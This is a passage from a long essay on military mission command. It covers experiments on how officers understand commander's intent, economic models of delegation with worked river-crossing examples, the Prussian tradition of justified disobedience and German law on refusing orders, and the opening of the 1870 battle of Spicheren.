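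The stricter figure is probably too harsh. Under mission command, two officers can choose different actions that achieve the same result, and the battalion commanders may have accepted some of the differences for that reason. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, which they were not, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around 53 per cent would run from about 36 to 69 per cent.

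The company commanders' reasoning is more worrying than the percentage. Those whose decisions matched their commander's intent first established where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally did not mention the statement. Some refused to decide without more information, and some stuck to their assigned mission while a nearby event put the battalion's larger aim at risk. In some cases, battalion and company commanders disagreed on what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

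All 16 had given a backbrief, which showed that they could explain the plan but did not test what they would do when it failed. A superior could test this by adding a few questions. In the river example, the brigade commander could ask what the battalion will do if the bridge is destroyed, if the battalion takes it without a fight, or if the radio fails.

Klein lists seven kinds of information that a statement of intent can convey: the purpose, the objective, the sequence of steps, the rationale for the plan, the key decisions, unwanted outcomes, and other constraints. All seven would be hard to fit into the brief paragraph that the army recommends. Klein prefers exercises that give leaders feedback on how well others have understood them, and does not propose a checklist.

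### Doctrine and daily practice

These measurements are about thirty years old and come from an army that had added commander's intent to its main manual only in 1982. More recent complaints are about whether superiors allow initiative at all. After the 2019 manual appeared, two retired colonels, Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, reviewed 52 student research projects from the Army War College for an article in War Room, the college's online journal. They found that excessive bureaucracy in garrison (at the home base) was one obstacle to mission command. For example, soldiers had to fill in a risk-planning form before travelling for leisure.

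Orsi and Mundell blame micromanagement at the home base on risk aversion and a lack of trust. In focus groups, battalion and brigade-level commanders and senior sergeants doubted that their captains, majors and mid-ranking sergeants had the experience to run things there. When something goes wrong, the two colonels write, the army tends to create a checklist and send similar decisions up the whole chain of command, much as Bungay would predict. They add that micromanaging is easier at the base, where everyone is within reach, than in the field, where units are spread over kilometres. Soldiers therefore spend much of their working lives under a style of command that the army wants them to abandon in war.

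According to *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), differences in trust alone can make one unit excellent at mission command and another poor at it. Heath Major, a U.S. Army captain, argued in a 2013 thesis that uneven experience and inconsistent training would prevent many battalion commanders from using mission command. Crane, who taught at the Army War College, found that his students usually took the term to mean that they could do as they wished within loose guidelines while their own subordinates did exactly as they were supposed to.

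Almost all of this evidence is testimony from officers, many of whom want more mission command than they see. None of them measured how often superiors overrule or bypass subordinates. Still, the complaints span several ranks and years, and British soldiers have made similar ones about life in barracks. Given these complaints, an army's manual is not a safe guide to how its units will behave.

Supporters of mission command reply that armies can train the habit. General Stephen Townsend and his co-authors, whom Orsi and Mundell quote, want leaders to practise it every day until it becomes second nature. The U.S. Army tells commanders to use mission orders in training, where mistakes do little harm, and to support subordinates who make honest mistakes. *Paying the Mission Command Bill* recommends drilling routine tasks until they need no thought, so that people can focus on new problems. It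 also recommends shared experience, including sport and social events, to help commanders and subordinates learn how each other think.

Shattuck's results suggest that time together may not help much by itself. His company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer showed no clear advantage. With only 16 officers, he could easily have missed a modest effect, but the finding supports Klein's preference for direct feedback. Shattuck proposed turning the experiment into regular training. The commander and subordinates would be filmed separately as they reasoned aloud about the same unexpected events, and would then watch the recordings together. A unit could try this with an order, a few invented events and a video camera. Shattuck predicted dramatic improvement, but his experiment had measured only how the four battalions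 performed before any such training.

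## When delegation pays: what organisation theory predicts

Many of Shattuck's company commanders misread the situation or lost sight of the intent. Even a subordinate who understands both perfectly may have slightly different aims from the superior, and a sensible decision in one place can disrupt units elsewhere. Organisation theorists and economists have studied these problems since the 1960s, mostly with companies in mind, and some of their results give a rough measure of how much freedom is worth granting.

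### Information and interdependence

Jay Galbraith, an American organisation theorist, argued in the 1970s that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to exchange while they carry it out. Routine work can run on rules. People refer anything the rules do not cover to their superior, which works until problems arrive faster than the superior can deal with them. The organisation can then set targets and let subordinates work out how to meet them. That is close to a mission order, although Galbraith bases his argument on the overload of superiors rather than on initiative or morale.

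Galbraith suggested four further remedies for when targets are not enough. An organisation can allow slack, such as spare time, so that small delays do not matter, or give each unit everything it needs to work alone. It can also improve the flow of information up and down the hierarchy, or let people at the same level deal with each other directly. The mission order for the bridge uses some of these remedies by giving the battalion its own engineers and allowing half an hour of slack between taking the bridge and starting the crossing.

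Units need different amounts of contact depending on how they rely on one another. James D. Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967) and matched each with a method of coordination.

| Interdependence | What it means | How to coordinate | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Units work separately but draw on the same resources | Standard rules | Two battalions guard separate stretches and share a fuel depot |
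| Sequential | One unit's work must be finished before another's starts | A plan or schedule | Engineers clear the bridge before vehicles cross |
| Reciprocal | Each unit keeps changing what the other has to do | Mutual adjustment | Infantry and tanks clear a village together |

This complicates the usual advice to tighten control wherever units depend closely on each other. A schedule suits the queue for the bridge because everyone can predict who needs what and when. It would not help much in the village, where the infantry and tanks depend on each other even more but nobody can predict what either will need. Thompson expected organisations to put such units together under one local head and give that group some autonomy.

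### One decision, four ways to make it

Galbraith and Thompson wrote mainly about information and coordination. Economists added differing aims. Their standard example fits the river with a change of labels.

Suppose the battalion has taken the bridge and must push out beyond it to protect the crossing. If it stops too close, the enemy can still hit the bridge, and if it goes too far, it will be strung out and hard to support. The right distance is θ (theta) kilometres, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the battalion commander can see what it is. Brigade wants the battalion to stop at θ. The battalion commander is bolder and always prefers to go 200 metres further, to θ + b, where the bias b is 0.2. If the battalion stops at y, brigade's loss is the squared error, (y − θ)², so an error of 200 metres is four times as bad as one of 100. The battalion commander's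 loss is the squared distance from θ + b.

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w and the battalion stops at the midpoint, the average squared error is w²/12.

If brigade gives a fixed order, its best choice is 500 metres, the middle of the whole range. Here w = 1, so the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Brigade could instead ask the battalion commander for a report and then decide. If brigade believed every figure, the commander would add 200 metres to each one. Brigade would expect this and subtract 200, the commander would add more, and exact figures would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased informant in this position can credibly reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth.

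With b = 0.2 there can be two ranges, "near" and "far", divided at some distance a. On hearing "near", brigade orders the midpoint a/2, and on hearing "far" it orders (1 + a)/2. For the reports to be honest, a commander who finds that θ is exactly a must be indifferent between the two orders. The distance that commander would like, a + b, therefore lies halfway between them:

a + b = ½ × (a/2 + (1 + a)/2) = 1/4 + a/2

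so a = 1/2 − 2b = 0.1. "Near" means under 100 metres, and "far" means anything more. Brigade then orders 50 metres or 550. Weighting each range by its probability gives an average loss of (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.061, or in general 1/48 + b². More detail is impossible, because the same condition makes every range 4b wider than the one before, and three such ranges would not fit into a kilometre.

Under full delegation, the battalion stops wherever its commander likes. That is always 200 metres too far, so the loss is b², or 0.040.

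Finally, brigade can delegate with a limit: go as far as you judge right, but no further than 800 metres. When θ is below 0.6, the limit makes no difference and the loss is 0.04. When θ is between 0.6 and 1, the battalion stops at 800 metres, the midpoint of that range, and the average loss is 0.4²/12 = 0.0133. These cases have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, so the overall loss is 0.024 + 0.0053 = 0.029. In general it is

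(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × (2b)²/12 = b² − 4b³/3.

The best limit is 1 − b. A limit c affects the outcome only when θ lies between c − b and 1, and brigade wants the battalion to stop at the midpoint of that range. Setting c = ½ × (c − b + 1) gives c = 1 − b.

The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger bias. The typical error is the square root of the loss.

| Arrangement | Loss, b = 0.05 | Loss, b = 0.2 | Typical error, b = 0.2 | Loss, b = 0.4 |
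|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.083 | 0.083 | 289 m | 0.083 |
| Report, then brigade decides | 0.016 | 0.061 | 247 m | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 200 m | 0.160 |
| Delegation up to 1 − b | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 171 m | 0.075 |

Bounded discretion does better than both full delegation and a fixed order in every column, but how much the limit matters depends on the bias. With a bias of 50 metres, it hardly matters. With a bias of 400 metres, full delegation is nearly twice as bad as a fixed order, and brigade needs to set the limit at 600 metres. Once the bias reaches 500 metres, the best limit is also 500 metres, and the battalion commander has no useful discretion left. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule for using the commander's information does better in this example, even one that responds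 to reports partly at random. They credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with showing in 1991 that the same limit is best among rules without randomness. Bengt Holmström first set out the general problem, in which a superior chooses the set of actions open to a subordinate, in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984).

Perhaps the most surprising result is that brigade does better to hand the decision to a battalion commander it knows is biased than to ask for advice, because the information lost in a vague report does more harm than the bias. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that this holds more generally, unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. In the river example, full delegation is better than reporting whenever honest reports could convey any information (b below 0.25), and a fixed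 order is better than full delegation once b exceeds about 0.29.

Subordinates who choose what to find out, such as commanders who control their own scouts, are an exception. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can investigate which decision would suit him, which would suit his superior, or some of each. If he makes the decision, he investigates what suits him. If he can only advise, he knows that the superior will discount advice based on that, so in some cases he gathers information that is equally useful to both. Asking for his advice then works better than delegating.

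### Keeping the promise

The limit of 800 metres works only if brigade sticks to it. When the battalion stops at 500 metres, brigade can work out that θ was 300 and will be tempted to pull it back. If it does, the battalion commander will allow for that next time, and the arrangement turns back into reporting. Superiors therefore have a reason to tolerate some errors they can see and correct, in addition to the damage to morale and learning that worried Prince William in 1858.

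Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, examined whether a superior can make the promise credible without a binding contract. In their model, a superior deals with a long series of subordinates, so overruling one damages the superior's reputation with the rest. The more the superior cares about future decisions, the more discretion the superior can credibly offer. They note that many firms use limits of this sort, letting managers approve investments up to a certain size. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they showed that a simple range of permitted actions is also the best rule in a broader class of problems, provided the two sides' aims are close enough.

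A brigade commander may not know how bold a particular battalion commander is. According to Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a superior who dislikes large errors strongly enough should set the same limit for everyone rather than try to sort subordinates by offering them different terms. However, Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that when only a few situations are possible, the superior does better to allow a few well-separated options than to set a single limit. A subordinate who would like to go slightly too far then has to choose between going much too far and not overstepping at all.

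### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has the right to overrule a subordinate but knows little about the matter will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

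In their model, both people must work to find out which option is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and then imposes a choice. The subordinate's findings affect the outcome only in the remaining 1 − E of cases, so the subordinate's reward for finding things out is proportional to 1 − E. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward falls by half, and the subordinate makes less effort. If a brigade commander has a live video feed of a battalion, the battalion may therefore scout less.

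Delegating formal authority restores the subordinate's incentive, but it also leads to some decisions the superior would not have made. Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should keep the decisions they already know a great deal about, and delegate those that matter less to them or on which they can trust the subordinate. They also find that a busy superior can be an advantage. A superior with many subordinates has no time to investigate each proposal, and subordinates who know this take more trouble over their proposals. Urgency also loosens control, because a superior with little time checks a proposal only briefly before approving it.

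This argument against close supervision does not apply when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with theft. In those cases, Aghion and Tirole expect more monitoring to improve behaviour. An army can therefore watch closely how soldiers treat prisoners without discouraging them from looking for fords.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", which resembles the US Navy's command by negation. The subordinate starts without approval, and the superior can stop the action later but loses something by doing so. The superior therefore intervenes when a great deal is at stake and lets smaller disagreements pass. Initiative and control both fall between their levels under full delegation and under prior approval. Dessein, however, found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. The two results may be compatible,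 because a superior who loses little by vetoing will do it often, and subordinates will start proposing whatever is likely to pass.

Subordinates may also withhold information that a superior could use to overrule them. In the model, this happens when the subordinate's aims differ enough from the superior's, while a subordinate who cannot be overruled loses nothing by keeping the superior informed. Armies that demand both initiative and prompt reports should expect reporting to get worse before initiative does if superiors use the reports mainly to intervene.

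### When two units must fit together

Coordination looks like the best argument for central control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, American politicians called for a single director of national intelligence, arguing that the agencies needed to coordinate better. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) uses this debate to introduce the research of Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek.

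Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled a company with two divisions, which can stand for two battalions crossing the river at different points. Each battalion has a best time to cross, which depends on the conditions on its own stretch, but both do better if they cross at about the same time. A battalion's loss is the squared gap between its crossing time and its best time, plus δ (delta) times the squared gap between the two crossing times, where δ measures how much coordination matters. Each commander knows only the conditions on his own stretch, and gives weight λ (lambda) to his own battalion's loss and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = 0.5 he cares about both equally.

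The commanders can report to brigade, which then sets both times, or they can talk to each other and decide separately. They exaggerate in both cases. If brigade decides, they exaggerate more as δ rises, because each expects a compromise and overstates his case to pull it his way. If they decide for themselves, a higher δ makes them more candid, because each has more to lose from a mismatch. Brigade still gets more accurate reports than the commanders give each other, but this advantage shrinks as coordination becomes more important. As a result, decentralising works better at any finite δ above zero if λ is between 0.5 and 17/28 (about 0.61). Central control works better only if coordination is important and the commanders are strongly biased towards their own battalions.

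The margin can be tiny, though. The next table applies the model's formulas with δ = 1. Losses are scaled so that a fixed timetable with no reports has a loss of 1. The last two rows add cases in which the battalions cannot talk to each other or do not try.

| Arrangement | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable for both | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both report and brigade decides | 0.421 | 0.446 |
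| The commanders talk, then each decides | 0.420 | 0.458 |
| No talking, but each allows for the other | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Each crosses at its own best time | 2.000 | 2.000 |

Who decides makes a difference of less than 3 per cent in either column. Without the link between the battalions, the loss from decentralised decisions is 60 per cent higher when λ is 0.6. Even then, commanders do better than a fixed timetable if they stay close to when they expect the other to cross. Commanders who ignore each other do twice as badly as the timetable, which is roughly what Dayan complained of in Sinai. An army that wants to decentralise should therefore worry at least as much about radios and liaison officers between neighbouring units as about the wording of its orders.

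### A break-even test

Nobody solves these equations during an operation, but a rougher test captures much of the same trade-off. Under this test, a subordinate should depart from the plan when the local gain from doing so, D, is greater than p × C, where p is the chance that departing upsets other units and C is the harm if it does.

Suppose that moving to the ford at once would get the brigade across 60 minutes sooner, but the battalion would have a one-in-ten chance of running into its neighbour's fire, and the resulting confusion would delay the brigade by 300 minutes. The expected delay, p × C, is then 30 minutes, which is less than the 60 minutes saved, so the battalion should go. At a one-in-five chance the expected delay equals the time saved, and above that the battalion should keep to the plan.

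The test can also show how long it is worth waiting for an answer, which the U.S. Army's rule for departing from orders leaves to judgement. Suppose brigade can say for certain whether the move would disrupt anyone else, and each minute of waiting reduces the gain by a minute. Moving at once gains 60 − 30 = 30 minutes on average. Waiting L minutes and moving only if brigade agrees gains 0.9 × (60 − L) minutes on average, which is better if the answer takes less than about 27 minutes.

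The battalion commander can usually estimate D, but p and C depend on units out of sight. Commanders can easily underestimate p when many units are involved. If eight units each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being disrupted, the chance that at least one will be is 34 per cent. A bold commander is also likely to overestimate D. Brigade can help by stating in its order which units rely on the battalion and what they need from it. It can also lower p and C in advance with Galbraith's remedies, such as slack in the timings. A tight artillery timetable raises both.

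The test is too permissive for the worst outcomes. It treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a moderate delay, which makes sense only if the brigade can survive the disaster and try again.

### What the models leave out

Social scientists have applied this reasoning to armed forces, though not always to command in battle. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats a civilian government as the superior and the military as the subordinate, and examines how closely the government monitors and when officers comply. The book is more about political control than about how a brigade should order a river crossing. The numbers above are deduced from assumptions, and their value for battle depends on whether the factors left out would change the ranking.

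The most obvious of these is an enemy. In the river example, θ is a fact of nature that nobody is trying to manipulate. An enemy who learned about the 800-metre limit could put his guns at 900 metres, and one who knew that the battalion commander was bold could retreat to draw the battalion forward. A fixed timetable is even easier to exploit once the enemy has seen it used. Limits of the kind that work well in a company's investment budget may therefore need to change from one military operation to the next.

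In the table, the four arrangements at the bridge also take no time. In practice, the fixed order is ready before the battalion moves, while a report has to travel to brigade and an order has to come back. Counting this delay would make reporting look worse than it does in the table, but it would not affect a commander who decides on the spot or favour delegation over a fixed order.

The model's most important assumption for mission command is that the battalion commander sees θ perfectly. Suppose instead that his estimate is right on average but has a random error with variance v, and that he acts on it as if it were exact. Under full delegation, brigade's loss then rises from b² to b² + v. With b = 0.2, a fixed order is better once v exceeds 0.043, which corresponds to a typical misjudgement of about 208 metres. An army can therefore have reason to keep a subordinate on detailed orders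 either because his aims differ from his superior's or because he misjudges the ground. A better statement of intent may reduce b by bringing their aims closer together, but it will not improve his judgement of the ground, which takes training and experience.

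## The Prussian tradition of justified disobedience

Delegation with a limit, such as the 800 metres beyond the bridge, works only if the subordinate respects the limit. Yet Prussian officers admired several men who had overstepped theirs. Frederick the Great, who ruled from 1740 to 1786, drilled his infantry into rigid formations and expected his generals to obey. But most of his officers were noblemen, who owed the king their service but believed their honour belonged to them, not to him.

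By around 1860 some senior officers were proud of this tradition. Prince Friedrich Karl of Prussia, a corps commander, wrote in an essay on the Prussian officer spirit that no other army gave its officers such independence from their superiors. Stahel, who quotes the essay in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, adds that these officers' training and closed social world settled much of their thinking in advance, so a general who let them use their judgement took a smaller risk than it might seem.

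### The stories and the evidence

At Zorndorf, on 25 August 1758, Frederick fought a Russian army, and both sides suffered terrible losses. In an anecdote that has several versions and may be invented, he repeatedly orders his cavalry commander, Friedrich Wilhelm von Seydlitz, to charge, and finally warns that Seydlitz will answer for the battle with his head. Seydlitz replies that the king may have his head afterwards, but that he would like to use it in the king's service until then. He waits for the right moment, then charges. The charges themselves are well documented, and they rescued the Prussian infantry.

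The evidence for the Marwitz story is weaker. Russian, Austrian and Saxon troops sacked Frederick's palace at Charlottenburg in 1760, and he wanted revenge. He supposedly ordered Johann Friedrich Adolf von der Marwitz, of the elite Gensdarmes cavalry regiment, to plunder Hubertusburg, the Saxon elector's hunting lodge. Marwitz answered that the job might suit an officer of a free battalion (irregulars raised for the war) but not a commander of the king's Gensdarmes, and resigned. His gravestone reads "Chose disgrace where obedience did not bring honour".

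Marwitz's nephew composed that inscription and wrote his account of the refusal about 70 years after the supposed event. Meyer (2014), in *Befehl verweigert und Ungnade erlitten?* ("Order refused and disgrace suffered?"), compared this account with the literature and found both the refusal and the disgrace seriously doubtful, more legend than attested history. The nephew may also have had a motive to promote the story, since he had gone to prison in 1811 for opposing the crown's reforms on behalf of the nobility.

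A rival account credits General Friedrich Christoph von Saldern with the refusal. According to Küster, who recorded the conversation on Saldern's behalf, Frederick told Saldern to pack up the lodge's furniture so that the proceeds could go to the field hospitals, and hinted at a reward. Saldern replied that this was contrary to his honour and his oath. He left the army, but after the peace of 1763 Frederick made him an inspector of troops, and by 1766 he was a lieutenant general.

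Even this version has a problem with its dates. The conversation is usually placed on 21 January 1761, with the troops due to leave the next morning. *Friedrich II. Im Schatten des Preußenkönigs* (Legal and Legal, 2022) draws on a 38-page report by the steward of Hubertusburg, George Samuel Götze. He dated the start of the affair to 18 January and the departure of the last looters, who belonged to Colonel Quintus Icilius's free battalion, to 7 May. Götze also recorded the colonel's assurance that he could not possibly accept such a commission. The use of an irregular battalion would be consistent with a regular officer having refused, but does not prove that one did.

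A signed armistice documents the case of General Ludwig Yorck. Under a treaty of February 1812, Prussia had to lend Napoleon an army corps for his invasion of Russia. Some officers, including Clausewitz, left the army rather than serve the French. Yorck stayed and came to command the corps. On 30 December 1812, with Napoleon's main army in ruins, he signed the armistice with the Russians at Tauroggen, which made the corps neutral. He did not have the consent of his king, Frederick William III. The royal court sent an order suspending him until a court martial could hear the case, but two months later Prussia allied itself with Russia, and Yorck became a national hero. Historians have argued over whether the king had privately given him some latitude beforehand, which would make him less disobedient than the legend suggests.

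The saying that officers quote most often comes from Friedrich Karl's essay. After an officer had calmly carried out an order, a high-ranking general told him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. "Staff officer" here translates *Stabsoffizier*, which means an officer ranked major or above, not a member of a headquarters staff. In a version popular in English, the prince himself rebukes a major who has blundered. The essay does not name the general or say what the order was or what went wrong. The passage is good evidence of what a Prussian corps commander wanted his officers to believe, but weak evidence that the conversation took place.

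These stories are also a biased sample. Seydlitz's charge succeeded, Yorck's king changed sides, and Frederick found he still needed Saldern. Officers who disobeyed and then lost a battle rarely became models for cadets. Being right did not guarantee forgiveness either. In October 1758 another member of the Marwitz family, Georg Wilhelm, refused to mark out the camp at Hochkirch where the king wanted it, because the site was open to surprise attack. The Austrians did surprise the Prussians there, but according to a nineteenth-century account, Marwitz still fell into disgrace.

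### Three different acts

The stories have a broken order in common, but the officers in them were doing different things.

| Act | Whose purpose it serves | Example | Does mission command license it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the method | The superior's | Taking the ford when the bridge is down | Yes, under conditions |
| Refusing on grounds of honour or law | None of the superior's; the officer will not take part | Saldern at Hubertusburg | No; the justification has to come from law or conscience |
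| Substituting one's own policy | The officer's own view of what the state needs | Yorck at Tauroggen | No |

*Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015), written by a lieutenant colonel in the German army, sets out that army's conditions for changing the method. These conditions resemble the American rule for departing from orders, including the requirement to ask first if there is time. Officers may depart from their mission only after a fundamental change in the situation. To recognise such a change, they ask whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop.

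Sonnenberger describes a further freedom that no manual codifies, which he infers from the logic of the doctrine. An officer may go beyond even the superior's intent in order to seize an opportunity the superior never imagined, or to save a unit from losses far out of proportion to what it could achieve. This freedom is much riskier because only the officer's professional judgement then limits what he does.

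Seydlitz does not meet these conditions, so he is a poor model for mission command. The king was on the same battlefield, knew that the cavalry had not moved, and repeated the order. Seydlitz may have judged the moment better, and he served the king's purpose, but he could reach the king and overrode his decision. A modern superior who repeats an order after a subordinate says it is too early has the right to be obeyed, unless the order is unlawful.

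Yorck, by contrast, comes close to passing. The destruction of Napoleon's army was a fundamental change, the Russians wanted a decision, and Berlin was far away. The king might well have given different orders had he foreseen the winter of 1812. But Yorck lacked the authority for his decision, because a corps commander can decide how to fight the king's enemies but not who they are. The Australian rule for an outdated intent covers this by requiring subordinates to choose a solution within their own authority.

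Without that restriction, an officer can justify almost anything by describing the purpose broadly enough. Stahel reports that by the Second World War senior German officers quite often pursued operations of their own choosing and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose broad enough to cover almost any attack.

The Russian general Karl Woide, one of the most influential admirers of German initiative, saw this danger early. He credited initiative with much of Prussia's success in 1870, and in 1895 he published a book on the independence of subordinate leaders. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*, a retired Greek general's essay on the book, quotes Woide's contrast between the success of "intelligent insubordination" and the disasters of literal obedience. But Woide also called initiative a double-edged sword, wanted defined limits on it, and warned against confusing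 it with a fury for attacking regardless of circumstances. The Russian army put his books on its academies' reading lists but changed little. In Germany, critics who thought independence had gone too far partly blamed him.

### Obedience under Hitler

Few officers raised on Marwitz's epitaph refused Hitler's worst orders. The Commissar Order of June 1941 required German troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers. The historian Felix Römer found reports of such shootings from more than 80 per cent of the German divisions on the Eastern Front. Some commanders accepted Hitler's purpose but objected to the method, often because the order made Soviet soldiers fight harder. They pressed for a change, and Hitler suspended the order in 1942.

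German generals were capable of disobeying orders when their own troops were at stake. In December 1941 Hans von Sponeck withdrew a division from the Kerch peninsula in Crimea, against orders, to save it from being cut off. A court martial sentenced him to death. Hitler commuted the sentence to imprisonment, but the SS shot Sponeck in 1944. He was long remembered as a man of conscience, but the historian Erik Grimmer-Solem later showed that the division Sponeck had commanded earlier in 1941 had worked closely with the SS as it murdered Jews in Ukraine. Sponeck's retreat is a good example of the freedom to preserve a unit that Sonnenberger describes. An officer could evidently exercise that freedom and still not refuse to take part in a crime.

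The German military penal code already made subordinates punishable as accomplices if they knew that an order aimed at a crime, so a gap in the law does not explain the lack of refusals. But a decree of May 1941 removed the duty to prosecute soldiers for crimes against Soviet civilians, which left the rule with little practical force in the East. Fear of punishment explains less than many defendants later claimed. Christopher Browning, who studied a police battalion that shot Jews in Poland, noted that no defendant in hundreds of postwar trials had documented a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Many officers also shared enough of the regime's aims to obey.

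Some soldiers did refuse. In July 1942 Albert Battel, a lieutenant in the Polish town of Przemyśl, had troops block the bridge over the San to keep the SS out of the Jewish ghetto. Battel, who survived the war, then used army lorries to bring dozens of families to the garrison's barracks.

The officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 drew a much more radical conclusion from the tradition. Ludwig Beck, their choice for head of state, was chief of the general staff in 1938 when he wrote that a soldier's obedience ends where knowledge, conscience and responsibility forbid an order. He urged the generals to resign together, and when they would not, he resigned alone. The conspirators reportedly cited Marwitz to argue that a man answers to his conscience before his political leader, although there is little evidence for this. One of them, Peter Yorck von Wartenburg, was a descendant of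 the general at Tauroggen.

Their plot combined a refusal on moral grounds with an attempt to replace the state's policy. They did not, and could not, justify it as a better way of meeting Hitler's intent. The coup also relied on other officers' obedience. The plotters ordered Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion to seal off the government quarter in Berlin, and he began to do so. Remer turned against them after he spoke to Hitler by telephone and learned that Hitler was alive.

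### The duty to refuse in German law

The founders of the Bundeswehr, the West German army created in 1955, put the rules for refusing orders into law instead of relying on an officer's sense of honour. The Soldiers Act of 1956 requires soldiers to carry out orders completely, promptly and as well as they can. They may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, such as cleaning a superior's private boots. They must refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. Disobeying a binding order can bring up to three years in prison if it has serious consequences, and more in the gravest cases.

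The law treats soldiers who wrongly obey an order differently from those who wrongly refuse one. Soldiers who obey a criminal order are guilty only if they recognise the crime or if it is obvious from what they know. Soldiers who refuse an order because they wrongly think it violates human dignity escape responsibility only if they could not have avoided the error and could not reasonably have been expected to use a legal remedy instead. In doubtful cases, therefore, soldiers are usually safer obeying. This keeps the army working, but it also makes the duty to refuse strongest for flagrant crimes and less useful as guidance when a soldier merely suspects one.

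German courts have extended the protection somewhat. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had stopped work on a software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The court based its decision on his freedom of conscience.

None of this is part of mission command. Sonnenberger leaves criminal orders out of his study of initiative because a soldier who refuses one is following a legal rule. An officer needs to know the superior's intent to change the method of carrying out an order, but not to refuse to shoot prisoners, and a clearer statement of intent would not make that order any more acceptable. German law has a separate procedure for orders that merely conflict. The soldier tells the second superior about the earlier order, obeys the later one if that superior insists, and informs the first superior.

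### Milley's two hills

In May 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, told an audience in Washington that subordinates should feel free to disobey a specific task to accomplish its purpose, which he called "disciplined disobedience". *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example. An officer is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but the enemy turns out to be on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to take Hill 102 without having to call back for permission.

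One of Milley's predecessors had already endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s, according to War on the Rocks, a site for debate on defence and security. An article there also calls this the least problematic argument for military disobedience, since few people want soldiers to carry out obviously counterproductive orders. The officer on Hill 102 is arguably obeying the more important part of his order, its purpose. Milley's later conduct as chairman of the Joint Chiefs raised the much harder question of when, if ever, an officer may act on his own authority to obstruct a president. Lawfare, a legal and national security site, separates that question from those of unlawful orders and "lawful but awful" ones.

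Even in the easy case, the right decision depends on what else Hill 101 was for. In Milley's example, the hill is part of a larger battle plan, and if a neighbouring company is about to cross the valley below, it may need someone on that hill whether or not the enemy is there. Milley was thinking of units that are cut off from their headquarters and have to decide this alone. Under the army's 2019 manual, an officer with a working radio should report and recommend the change if there is time.

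Milley promised a pat on the back for officers who disobey in this disciplined way. A scholar at the Army War College, quoted by the news site Breaking Defense, was less sure that the army would stand behind an officer without communications whose disciplined initiative led to heavy casualties or a friendly-fire incident. "We're still grappling with that," the scholar said.

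## When initiative wrecked the plan: Prussia and Germany from Spicheren to the Marne

The Prussian general staff readily defended officers whose initiative failed. In February 1864, during the war against Denmark, Prince Friedrich Karl attacked a fortified river crossing at Missunde a day early and failed, losing nearly 200 men. Moltke had written beforehand that crossing there would be very difficult, and later called it impossible. Yet Sonnenberger shows that the staff's published case study praised the prince's independent decision and enterprising spirit.

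Six years later this attitude affected a much larger plan. France declared war on Prussia in July 1870, and Moltke assembled 384,000 men near the border in three armies. Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, aged 73, commanded the First Army, the smallest, on the right. Friedrich Karl had the Second Army in the centre, and the Crown Prince of Prussia had the Third on the left. Moltke wanted the Second Army to hold the main French force near the river Saar while Steinmetz moved round to attack its flank and rear.

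### Spicheren, 6 August 1870

Moltke ordered Steinmetz to gather his army around Tholey, some 30 kilometres north of the Saar, and halt. Steinmetz instead marched the whole army south towards Saarbrücken, across roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army. Sonnenberger presents Steinmetz as heading straight at the French instead of going round them. Moltke's *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* attributes the move to a shortage of quarters, because the Second Army needed some of Steinmetz's villages, the ones further north were full, and another corps was on its way. Moltke adds that the supreme command had not intended the move.

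Around noon on 6 August, Georg von Kameke's division was the first to reach Saarbrücken. The French general Charles Frossard had left the heights just beyond the town and dug in on stronger ones at Spicheren. Kameke sensibly occupied the empty heights to protect the river crossing. When the French at Spicheren opened fire, he took them for the rearguard of a retreating army and attacked at once. He had one brigade on the spot against Frossard's corps of about 29,000.

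Neighbouring commanders heard the guns and came to help, two of them before they had any orders. They probably saved Kameke, but their troops arrived piecemeal. Companies from different regiments became mixed up, and three generals in turn took command. Another division halted about four miles from the French flank, apparently because woods muffled the noise of the battle, and camped at the place named in its orders. Moltke thought a determined attack by that division would have ended the battle.

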